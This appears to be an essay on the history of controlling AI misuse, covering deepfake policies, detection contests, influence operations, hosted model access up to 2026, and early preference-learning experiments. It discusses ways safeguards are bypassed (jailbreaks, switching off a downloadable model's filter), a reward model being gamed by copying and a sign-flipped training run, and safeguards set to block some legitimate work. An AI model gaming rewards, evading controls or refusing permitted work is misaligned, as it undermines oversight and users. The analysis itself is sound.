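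Facebook's narrow rule has some merit, since moderators can apply it fairly consistently. Facebook also argued that a false video it deleted would still circulate elsewhere, without a warning. Twitter's rule covered more, but it required moderators to predict harm. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) predicted that Twitter's narrow grounds for deletion would disappoint critics such as Biden and Pelosi. Twitter's rule also depended on detection, because Twitter reserved the right to do nothing when it could not tell whether a video had been altered.

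Reddit added its own ban on deceptive impersonation in January 2020. It said it had so far seen few malicious deepfakes of politicians and that pornographic deepfakes were the most common, according to The Irish Times' *Reddit bans misleading deepfakes ahead of US presidential election*.

Later rules depended even less on the technology used to make the media. By April 2023, X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the successor to Twitter's rule, also covered unaltered footage presented in a false context if harm was likely. For example, an old video of a riot posted as current news could violate the policy.

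### What the Deepfake Detection Challenge measured

Facebook launched a public contest in September 2019 to test how well software could recognise face swaps. Facebook put $10 million into the project, and its partners included Microsoft, the BBC and several universities. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes the data and results.

Earlier deepfake datasets had used few people, many of whom had never agreed to take part. Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who consented to having their faces altered, though it used only 960 in the finished dataset. Contestants received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. During the contest, a public scoreboard ranked their programs on 4,000 other clips. The final ranking used 10,000 hidden clips, half new footage of actors and half from the internet. No actor in the test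 clips appeared in the training clips, so a program could not succeed by memorising faces. Facebook also blurred, rotated and recoloured many test clips, and added dog masks and flower crowns to some.

The contest attracted 2,114 teams. Each program gave every clip a probability of being fake, and the organisers scored it by log loss:

log loss = −average of ln(q)

Here q is the probability the program assigned to the correct answer. A program that assigned 50% every time would score −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Lower scores are better, and about 40% of the final submissions scored worse than that.

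The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.428 on the hidden clips, which corresponds to a typical *q* of *e*^(−0.428), or about 65%. Facebook announced the winner's "accuracy" as 65.18%, against 82.56% for the best program on the public clips. The match suggests that these well-known figures are typical probabilities, not the share of clips the programs classified correctly.

Nearly all of the fall came from the internet videos:

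| Seferbekov's program | Log loss | Typical probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden clips of actors | 0.198 | 82% |
| Hidden clips from the internet | 0.661 | 52% |
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.693 | 50% |

The third-place team did better on the actors, at 0.170, but worse than guessing on the internet clips, at 0.704. The programs had learned more about fakes made by Facebook than about fakes in general. The results do not show whether the difference came from the face-swapping methods, the cameras or the way websites compress video.

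The programs were still somewhat useful on internet videos. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the programs looked better when judged only on how they ranked clips. Given one fake and one genuine clip, the best program scored the fake higher about 73% of the time. Dolhansky and colleagues reasonably concluded that such a program could help an expert who was already examining a suspicious video.

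Scanning every upload would again risk flagging real videos as fake. If Seferbekov's program had been set to catch 90% of the internet fakes, about 46% of the videos it flagged would have been real. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that fakes might make up less than one in a million videos on a real platform. They adjusted for this only partly, by counting each false flag 100 times. With that weighting, 54 correct flags would come with the equivalent of 4,600 false ones, so about 1% of flags would be correct.

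Later contests also used a hidden test. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), which used still images, teams received the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline. The organisers then ran the leading programs on a second set that no contestant had seen.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, had funded broader detection work since 2016. Its Media Forensics programme looked for three kinds of inconsistency in an image or video. The first two were digital, such as a patch with a different pattern of camera noise, and physical, such as a shadow pointing the wrong way. The third was a conflict with known facts, such as sunshine in a photograph of a city where it was raining that day. Checking for this third kind can expose a false caption on a real photograph, which a face-swap detector cannot do.

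Its successor, Semantic Forensics, began in 2020 and added text and audio. It aimed to detect falsified media, work out whether they came from their supposed source, and judge whether their makers had a malicious purpose. The last aim is close to what moderators have to decide. DARPA began handing the tools over in 2024 and published a catalogue of the programme's open-source software. Investigators have time to combine several such checks on one important video, but a platform has to sort through hundreds of thousands of uploads a day.

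### Fake faces on Facebook

On 20 December 2019 Facebook removed a network of 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that promoted The BL, an American media outlet, and often posted about US politics. Facebook linked the network to Epoch Media Group, another American media organisation, and to people in Vietnam working for it. Gleicher (2019) reported in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US* that about 55 million accounts, most of them outside the United States, followed at least one of the pages.

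Some of the accounts had AI-generated profile photographs of people who did not exist. Nimmo, Eib and colleagues (2019) studied part of the network in *#OperationFFS*, for Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). They knew of no earlier large-scale use of AI-generated faces.

The faces were not what gave the network away, though. Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, wrote that the company had acted on the accounts' behaviour and not on what they posted. The evidence that DFRLab (2019) listed was mostly of that kind:

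- Somebody had created some of the accounts in batches, a few minutes apart.
- In some groups every administrator was a fake account.
- Many accounts shared almost nothing except posts from The BL.
- Some used a scheduling tool that posted without human help.
- People in Vietnam ran many of the groups about American politics.

Only dozens of the network's fake accounts had AI-generated faces. Others used stolen photographs, sometimes of a person whose sex did not appear to match the supposed owner's. Facebook's automated systems removed many of the fake accounts before anyone announced that some of the faces were synthetic.

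Much of this evidence is metadata, information about an account or a file other than its content: when somebody created it, from which internet address, with what software. Each item is weak alone, but several together can be strong. In an invented example, suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a covert network. Suppose also that sign-up in a batch is 50 times as common among those accounts as among ordinary ones, automated posting 10 times as common, and sharing a single website 20 times as common. If the signals are independent, the odds for an account that shows all three are

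(1 / 999) × 50 × 10 × 20 ≈ 10 to 1

or a probability of about 91%. With only the first two signals, it would be about 33%. Real signals are seldom independent. The staff of a small newspaper might all join on the same morning, schedule their posts and share only their own site, so an investigator still has to check who they are.

Metadata also has the advantage that better image generators do not change it. Generated faces in 2019 often had mismatched glasses or garbled backgrounds. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that Midjourney, a newer generator, draws symmetrical glasses or removes them on request. But the people behind a network can hide their metadata too. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes a network run from Benin that posed as French. After Meta removed its pages, the operators switched to fake and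 hijacked accounts, used photographs that were probably AI-generated, and routed their traffic to appear to come from France, but Meta kept finding them.

Influence operations remained less sophisticated than many researchers had feared. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that operations using AI often produced broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still had the generator's watermark.

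### Denying real recordings

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, argued in the *California Law Review* in 2019 that deepfakes would also help people escape blame for things they had really done. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. They called this benefit the "liar's dividend". It grows as people learn about deepfakes, so public education campaigns could increase it. The doubts about President Bongo's video in Gabon were an early sign of the same distrust.

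Political scientists have since tested parts of the argument. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More viewers were uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had watched it on video.

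When those experiments were run, between 2020 and 2022, people apparently still believed what they saw on video, so the liar's dividend, though real, was weakest for the recordings that worried Chesney and Citron. Fakes have since become much better and more familiar, so the result for video may no longer hold. Detectors are of limited help, because one that is often wrong about internet videos cannot prove that a recording is genuine.

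### Fewer staff and a new law

Platforms have since lost some of the people who applied their 2020 political rules. X told Australia's online-safety regulator that after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it cut its trust-and-safety staff worldwide by about 30% and its safety engineers by about 80%. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, which it replaced with notes written by users. Facebook had relied on those partnerships to handle nearly everything its deepfake rule didn't cover.

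Outsiders can't easily tell what effect such staff cuts have, because the platforms hold the account records and choose what to publish. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence instead tests companies that sell fake engagement and checks how much of it survives. In its report *Social Media Manipulation*, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 units of engagement on seven platforms. The platforms removed just over half of the accounts on average, the best result in the series so far. X was among the better performers despite its cuts, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. Staff numbers are evidently a poor guide to this kind of enforcement, much of which is automated.

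American law now requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, which they used to do by choice. The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images, including "digital forgeries", of identifiable people without their consent. The criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026).

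A removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Each violation can cost the platform up to $53,088. E-mail services and broadband providers are exempt.

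Like Reddit's 2018 policy, the law covers both real and synthetic images and depends on consent. But its criminal ban applies to a forgery only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real image, so an obviously fake picture may fall outside the ban, however humiliating. The short deadline and the fines also encourage platforms to delete material before checking whether a complaint is valid. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the material no formal way to contest a removal, so any appeal depends on the platform.

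The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the platform rules. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. It soon warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which make sexual images from ordinary photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reported that the FTC's chairman has also asked platforms to share hashes of removed images, which would spare victims from reporting the same picture to every site. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* questioned whether the agency had the resources for the job.

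Even prompt removal comes after the harm, because colleagues or classmates may have saved the image before the victim finds it. Reddit could close a forum but could not alter FakeApp, just as Twitter could not change Tay.

Minnesota has tried to regulate the software directly with a law against nudification technology. In July 2026 xAI, the company behind the image-generating chatbot Grok, sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns such tools, including the use of Grok to depict people in bathing suits, but argues that the law is so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Grok is also available on X, which belongs to the same group of companies, so the business that receives the complaints could also change the model.

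## Controlling misuse through hosted access, from GPT-3 onward

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can step in before harmful content is made, because every request passes through its machines. A platform can remove a fake video only afterward. If a marketer wants to use the hosted model to write 10,000 fake reviews of a diet pill, the developer can turn the marketer away at registration, block the text, cap the number of reviews, find the requests later in its logs, or close the account. If the marketer uses a downloaded copy of GPT-2 instead, the developer will never know.

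### From central access licensing to structured access

The 2018 report on malicious use had suggested this arrangement under the name "central access licensing". Companies already sold image recognition this way, giving customers results without showing them the code. According to the report, a provider could slow its service enough to make automated phishing uneconomic, and could write terms of use that gave it grounds to sue.

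Hosted access also had weaknesses. An outsider might copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Preventing criminals from examining the technology would also prevent legitimate researchers from doing so. The provider or one of its employees might also misuse the AI, and some participants in the 2017 workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat.

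OpenAI adopted hosted access on 11 June 2020 for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It offered the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send in text and receive the model's continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and it could respond to misuse more easily, since nobody can adjust access to a model already made public.

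The first two reasons would have justified a hosted service even for a harmless model. Caution over GPT-2 had brought OpenAI only criticism, but caution and revenue were both reasons to host GPT-3. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much income OpenAI would have given up for safety.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out a theory of this approach, describing two kinds of control that a developer needs together. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the use controls by altering or rebuilding the model, for example by deleting a filter.

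By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access. OpenAI had only chosen which information to disclose, and the smaller models it released first were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane's other example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could then use the model however they liked. Shevlane argues that dual-use software generally has this problem, because no level of disclosure allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

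Shevlane also considered building the controls into a copy of the model that runs on the user's own computer. Researchers had designed networks that stop working if anyone changes their weights, and others that perform well only with a secret key. He called this approach an uphill struggle, though sometimes a necessary one, because a driverless car, for example, cannot depend on a constant internet connection.

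### GPT-3's controls, from application to ban

OpenAI launched the API as a private beta, so would-be customers had to join a waiting list and be approved before they could use it. In September, when it announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) said it had received tens of thousands of applications. The waiting list kept some people out and kept the number of users small enough for staff to learn what users were doing with the API.

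Approved customers could experiment, but they needed a second approval before opening an application to the public. By September 2020, OpenAI's reviewers were asking how risky the application was, who would use it, and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because a program that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is especially easy to abuse.

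According to Shevlane, OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It was wary of general chatbots but would probably have accepted one that discussed only mathematics. A developer could build such a chatbot by starting each prompt with a few sample questions and answers, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. The user's question came next, and GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could read the prompts, so it could in theory notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

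OpenAI listed content filters among the safeguards that could make an application safer, along with limits on input and output length and human review of the results. By 2022 it had its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

OpenAI also monitored use and set rate limits, which cap how much text an account can generate in a given time. The API's logs recorded what people asked for, so they gave OpenAI better evidence than the forums it had watched for GPT-2. But the logs were less informative when people used the model through a customer's application, and approved users could share their passwords.

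OpenAI's last control was to cut off customers whose applications caused or were meant to cause harm, including through harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam. It could also cut off well-meaning developers who did too little to stop users from misusing their applications.

Closing accounts hurts some abusers much more than others. If opening an account costs F and the account produces n messages before the developer closes it, the controls add

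F / n

to the cost of each message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false identity and a plausible application cost $20. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message has to send 20,000 messages to recover that, so a rate limit and an alert moderator could make the business unprofitable. A fraudster whose tailored messages earn $10 each on average breaks even after two. Against the fraudster, the developer has to rely on vetting, or on a model that refuses the request.

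### What misuse looked like by 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported on nearly two years of this work in March 2022. Miles Brundage, who wrote it with seven others, had co-chaired the 2017 workshop and could now compare some of the fears raised there with a company's records.

OpenAI first designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers that researchers had predicted, mainly misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that writes code. It then caught hundreds of people and groups attempting misuse for a much wider range of purposes. It gave two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse, and had foreseen other kinds but not expected them to be so common.

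A company with a content policy has to deal with both the medical spam and the racist role-play. Anyone who ran an e-mail service would have expected the spam. The role-play is more unusual because it need not deceive or target anyone, so the problem may be less that somebody is harming others than that a customer is using the product for something its maker finds repugnant.

OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected misuse to resemble past influence operations, which had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material might be the greater danger. This was consistent with CSET's 2021 tests, in which GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme.

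OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds of cases were spam, how many were political, or how many customers it had wrongly accused. It also counted only the cases it had detected. Somebody who used an approved marketing application to generate short political posts would have looked much like an ordinary customer, and the most careful propagandists may never have applied for access. So although the review is good evidence that petty commercial abuse was common, it does little to show that influence operations were rare.

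OpenAI acknowledged that it had filtered GPT-3's training data too lightly, because it first saw the model as a research project and not a product, and that it had been slow to act against misuse its policies did not clearly cover. It also found academic tests of language models less useful than it had hoped, since many measured one narrow bias or lumped everything together as "toxicity".

By then OpenAI had ended the waiting list, saying it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. People in supported countries could sign up and start quickly. Much of the work of controlling misuse therefore shifted from screening people before they had access to detecting abuse afterwards.

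### Principles for companies with servers

In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended principles for anyone who deploys a language model. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) groups them under three headings. To prohibit misuse, a provider should publish rules against uses such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforce them with rate limits, filters, approval of applications and monitoring. To reduce unintentional harm, it should test its models, train them with human feedback and document their weaknesses. Under the third heading, it should consult widely, publish what it learns, and treat the people who review the model's outputs decently.

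The first two headings keep the old division between misuse and accidents, but here the same company was responsible for both. The enforcement measures are nearly the same as those OpenAI already used for GPT-3.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive statements. Percy Liang of Stanford University commended the companies for taking a first step, but added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The principles set no minimum standard and included no outside check, so even a company with a poor filter could endorse them. The three companies hoped the principles would also be useful to developers who published their weights, but those developers cannot limit the rate at which strangers run a model on their own computers.

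### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, both released that year, show the difference. Each turns a written description into a picture and can produce fake photographs or pornography.

OpenAI had outside specialists attack DALL-E 2, added filters, and opened it to a limited group in April 2022 without releasing the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that an API followed seven months later, with limits on how many images outside customers could generate.

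Stability AI also began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted version opened, which left the company little time to study misuse before the weights got out. The company then released them openly.

Stable Diffusion came with a filter and a licence that prohibited certain uses. The filter mainly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through. Because the filter was distributed with the model, outsiders could reverse-engineer it and discover this, but anyone running the model on their own computer could also switch it off.

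| After release | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing what people ask for | OpenAI can read its logs | Only on Stability AI's own service |
| Stopping an abuser | Close the account | Find the person and enforce the licence |
| Improving the filter | Change it for everyone at once | Publish a new version that users may ignore |
| Limiting volume | Rate limits | Depends on the user's hardware |
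| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |
| Outside research | Mostly prompts and results | The model itself |

OpenAI could not recall images that users had already saved, and filters make mistakes. Stable Diffusion was a larger gap in its protection, because someone who was refused a sexual image of a colleague could download that model and use it instead. OpenAI's refusal would then not protect the colleague. Its restrictions still deterred people who would not bother to install software, at least until someone else offered them a similar tool through a website.

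### Three objections and their replies

Solaiman led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, which distributes downloadable models. Solaiman's 2023 paper arranges release methods on a six-level scale.

| Level | Example at its first release | What outsiders can study |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | DeepMind's Gopher | Only what the developer publishes |
| Staged | GPT-2 | More at each stage |
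| Hosted on a website or chat service | Midjourney | Individual prompts and results |
| API | GPT-3 | Prompts and results in bulk, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | The weights |
| Fully open | EleutherAI's GPT-J | The weights, code and training data |

At the third and fourth levels, the developer keeps the weights. More open levels generally give the developer less control over misuse and outsiders more ability to check the model. Solaiman does not recommend one level for every model.

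Critics object that hosted access lets private companies decide what everybody else may do. Solaiman points out that these decisions involve values. A filter may fail to distinguish sexual content from ordinary nudity, and one that blocks sensitive subjects can also block any mention of a minority group. Most of the companies are Western, but they have users around the world.

Shevlane replied that governments could set the rules for access, just as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent organisation could host models from many developers and decide who may use them. He also doubted that publishing a model's weights would distribute power. Each user would be free to use the model but would have no say in how others used it, and many tools mainly help people who already have authority. An employee, for example, cannot simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.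 This is a good answer to the claim that open release is democratic, but it does not show that companies will accept outside control, and OpenAI had designed GPT-3's rules itself.

The objection about research had more evidence behind it in 2020. OpenAI's programme for academics started with very few people and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. The Middlebury team could study GPT-3 and extremism through the API alone, but outsiders had to use a testing tool to work out the sizes of the models behind it. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing a model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results without handing over the weights. That would meet many scientific needs, but the developer could still refuse requests from critics.

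The remaining objection is that a rival's open release makes the restriction pointless, as Stable Diffusion partly did for DALL-E 2. Open releases took longer to match GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer group co-founded by Connor Leahy, the student who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private, released several open models, but they were far smaller. Downloadable models with about as many weights as GPT-3 arrived in 2022, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers and an international collaboration published BLOOM. By then OpenAI had had roughly two years since the API opened to learn from its logs. Shevlane estimated the equivalent delay for GPT-2 at four to seven months. The number of weights is only a rough guide to ability, but the comparison suggests that a restriction lasts longer when the model is expensive to copy.

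### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic offered it to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

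It had already used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
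- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

The owners of all three had fixed them by the time of the announcement. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it to confirm that the company had them in April. Anthropic also released a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

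OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 had been much weaker because it rested on misuses the company could imagine. Anthropic could name specific flaws in existing programs, and those programs' developers had seen enough to fix them.

The delay was also more useful than it had been with GPT-2, because companies could use the time to patch their software with help from Mythos Preview. This was coordinated disclosure on a very large scale, applied to software vulnerabilities, the kind of problem it was designed for.

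Anthropic also kept the weights on hosted services. Two graduates were unlikely to replicate Mythos Preview the way a pair had replicated GPT-2, but Anthropic expected other companies to catch up.

Some of the old problems remained. Anthropic chose the partners, and most of the famous ones were rich companies with large security teams. The 2018 report had predicted that new defences would reach such organisations first and small firms last. Anthropic answered that fixing a flaw in Linux or a web browser protects every user who installs the update.

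### Access later in 2026

By 2 June the first 50 or so organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The hard part was now checking, reporting and patching flaws quickly enough, rather than finding them.

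Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had been lobbying for access for two months, and that OpenAI was also vetting security researchers who wanted its more powerful tools. The title fairly summarises the objection about private power, which is that a firm without access might have to wait for whatever was left after a competitor had been served, without any public body having decided that it should.

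Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic opened the technology to the public a week later. It released one underlying model as two products: Fable 5, which anyone could use and which had safeguards that blocked or limited risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5, which was restricted to vetted partners. Anthropic set Fable's safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would obstruct some legitimate security work.

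The arrangement lasted three days. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood it to involve a way to bypass safeguards. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

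The episode shows that hosted access is an effective but blunt means of control. No government could have withdrawn GPT-2 in an evening. Shevlane had hoped that governments would make decisions about access more legitimate and more uniform, but this decision came without a public explanation and cut off Americans as well as the foreigners it was aimed at.

Mythos 5 returned first, to trusted American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring both models the next day with tighter safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic also agreed to closer testing with the government before releases. It started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

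In October Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three, so that a team could apply for the one that suited its work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version current in November, which is open to vetted security teams and life scientists. By default the company keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Fable 5.2 is the same model with safeguards for the general public. It scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic attributes this small gap to the safeguards.

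In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since scored 61% on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, although the two companies used different tasks. Another hosted model need not undo the restriction on access if its owner also vets users, but a downloadable one would. The defenders' head start would then protect them only where they had already installed patches.

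## Why misuse work stayed apart from technical alignment

In 2019 two groups at OpenAI were studying GPT-2. The policy staff wanted to know who might misuse it, while a group of safety researchers wanted to know whether a language model could learn a goal from people's judgements when nobody could write the goal down as a formula.

The policy staff mostly gathered evidence about people. Besides watching forums, Solaiman and colleagues talked to defence and intelligence officials, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists working on online abuse. They concluded that a spammer would still need a lot of human supervision to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2. They thought this gave somebody a reason to build an easy-to-use public service for producing such text, which unskilled people could then abuse.

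The safety researchers gathered evidence about training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and trained it in three steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a passage, and a paid worker picked the best one.
2. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices and gave any continuation a score, r.
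3. A program adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with higher scores, but penalised it for drifting too far from its original writing.

The quantity that the program tried to maximise was

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here x is the passage and y the continuation. The original GPT-2 gives that continuation the probability ρ, and the adjusted model gives it π. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the adjusted model produced cheerful nonsense that the reward model scored highly.

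The method worked well for style with only 5,000 comparisons. Workers preferred the trained model's "positive and happy" continuations to the original's 88% of the time. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet workers preferred its summaries of news stories to human-written ones 84% of the time. The model had learned what the workers rewarded, which was not quite what Ziegler and colleagues wanted. They suspected that some workers were checking mainly for copying because that was quick.

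One training run went much further wrong. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty for drifting in force, so the program was in effect maximising

−r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

The model was being trained to produce the worst-rated text that still read like English. Workers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out after the run had finished.

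This was an accident in the sense safety researchers used in 2016, because no hostile user was involved. But somebody with the code and the weights could reverse the sign on purpose. Ziegler and colleagues drew a lesson about accidents, that workers should be able to halt a bad training run.

The two groups knew about each other, so ignorance doesn't explain why their research stayed apart. Jeff Wu and Alec Radford co-wrote both the preference paper and the policy staff's report, and Ziegler and colleagues thanked Miles Brundage for comments.

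### Six possible reasons

Six explanations seem plausible, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers defined safety and alignment in ways that left misuse out | Written definitions |
| The problems called for different methods | Partly written, partly inferred from the research itself |
| The researchers had different employers, venues and funders | One written funding policy, otherwise inferred |
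| Early models could not follow or refuse instructions | Inferred, mainly from timing |
| Alignment researchers thought misuse mattered less or already had enough attention | Mostly inferred |
| Researchers feared for their field's reputation | Written, but second-hand |

### Definitions and methods

Misuse researchers and technical alignment researchers both defined their work in ways that kept the two fields apart. In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* contrasted its subject, intentional harm, with the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied.

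Two months later, Christiano (2018) defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to do what that person wanted. By the same reasoning, an AI that does its best to write a scam letter for a scammer is aligned with the scammer.

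Christiano preferred the narrow definition partly because a broader one would include problems that were "much less urgent" and would probably need "totally different techniques". The passage is about an AI's honest mistakes, such as misjudging what its operator wants. It doesn't mention misuse, so it isn't evidence that he dismissed it.

Christiano had earlier used the phrase "control problem", which also covered measures such as keeping an AI in a secure box. The new term left out those measures, which are the part a computer security specialist would have found most familiar.

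Definitions may not have caused the separation. People often write a definition to describe work they have already chosen. Christiano called his own definition of "alignment" extremely imprecise and had no strong view on whether the word should keep that meaning. A researcher who wanted to study misuse could have ignored it.

Differences in method probably mattered more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that people worried about misuse looked for lessons in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Preventing misuse meant trying to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, and preventing accidents meant trying to make an engineer more careful or more competent.

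The GPT-2 projects fit this description. Reading extremist forums does not help anyone tune a reward model, and the policy staff could not have used a better one to find out whether a government was preparing a propaganda campaign.

Citations show a similar pattern within technical research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers by how they cite one another, and found eight clusters with a substantial amount of safety research, containing 15,197 papers. Three clusters, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness, which includes resisting deliberate attacks. Two were about interpreting what networks do, and three, with about 4,000 papers, were about reward learning, the subject of Ziegler's experiment.

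So by 2022, research on attacks and research on learning human goals both counted as AI safety but had largely separate literatures. This is only indirect evidence about misuse, because the biggest robustness cluster was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are attacks on AI systems rather than uses of AI to attack people. Toner and Acharya also limited AI safety to technical research, not legal, political or social work, which would exclude much of what the policy staff did with GPT-2.

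### Employers, venues and money

Most of the institutions that studied misuse did not employ alignment researchers, which may have kept the subjects apart. A graduate student in machine learning would not normally meet a terrorism analyst from Middlebury or read a Black Hat talk.

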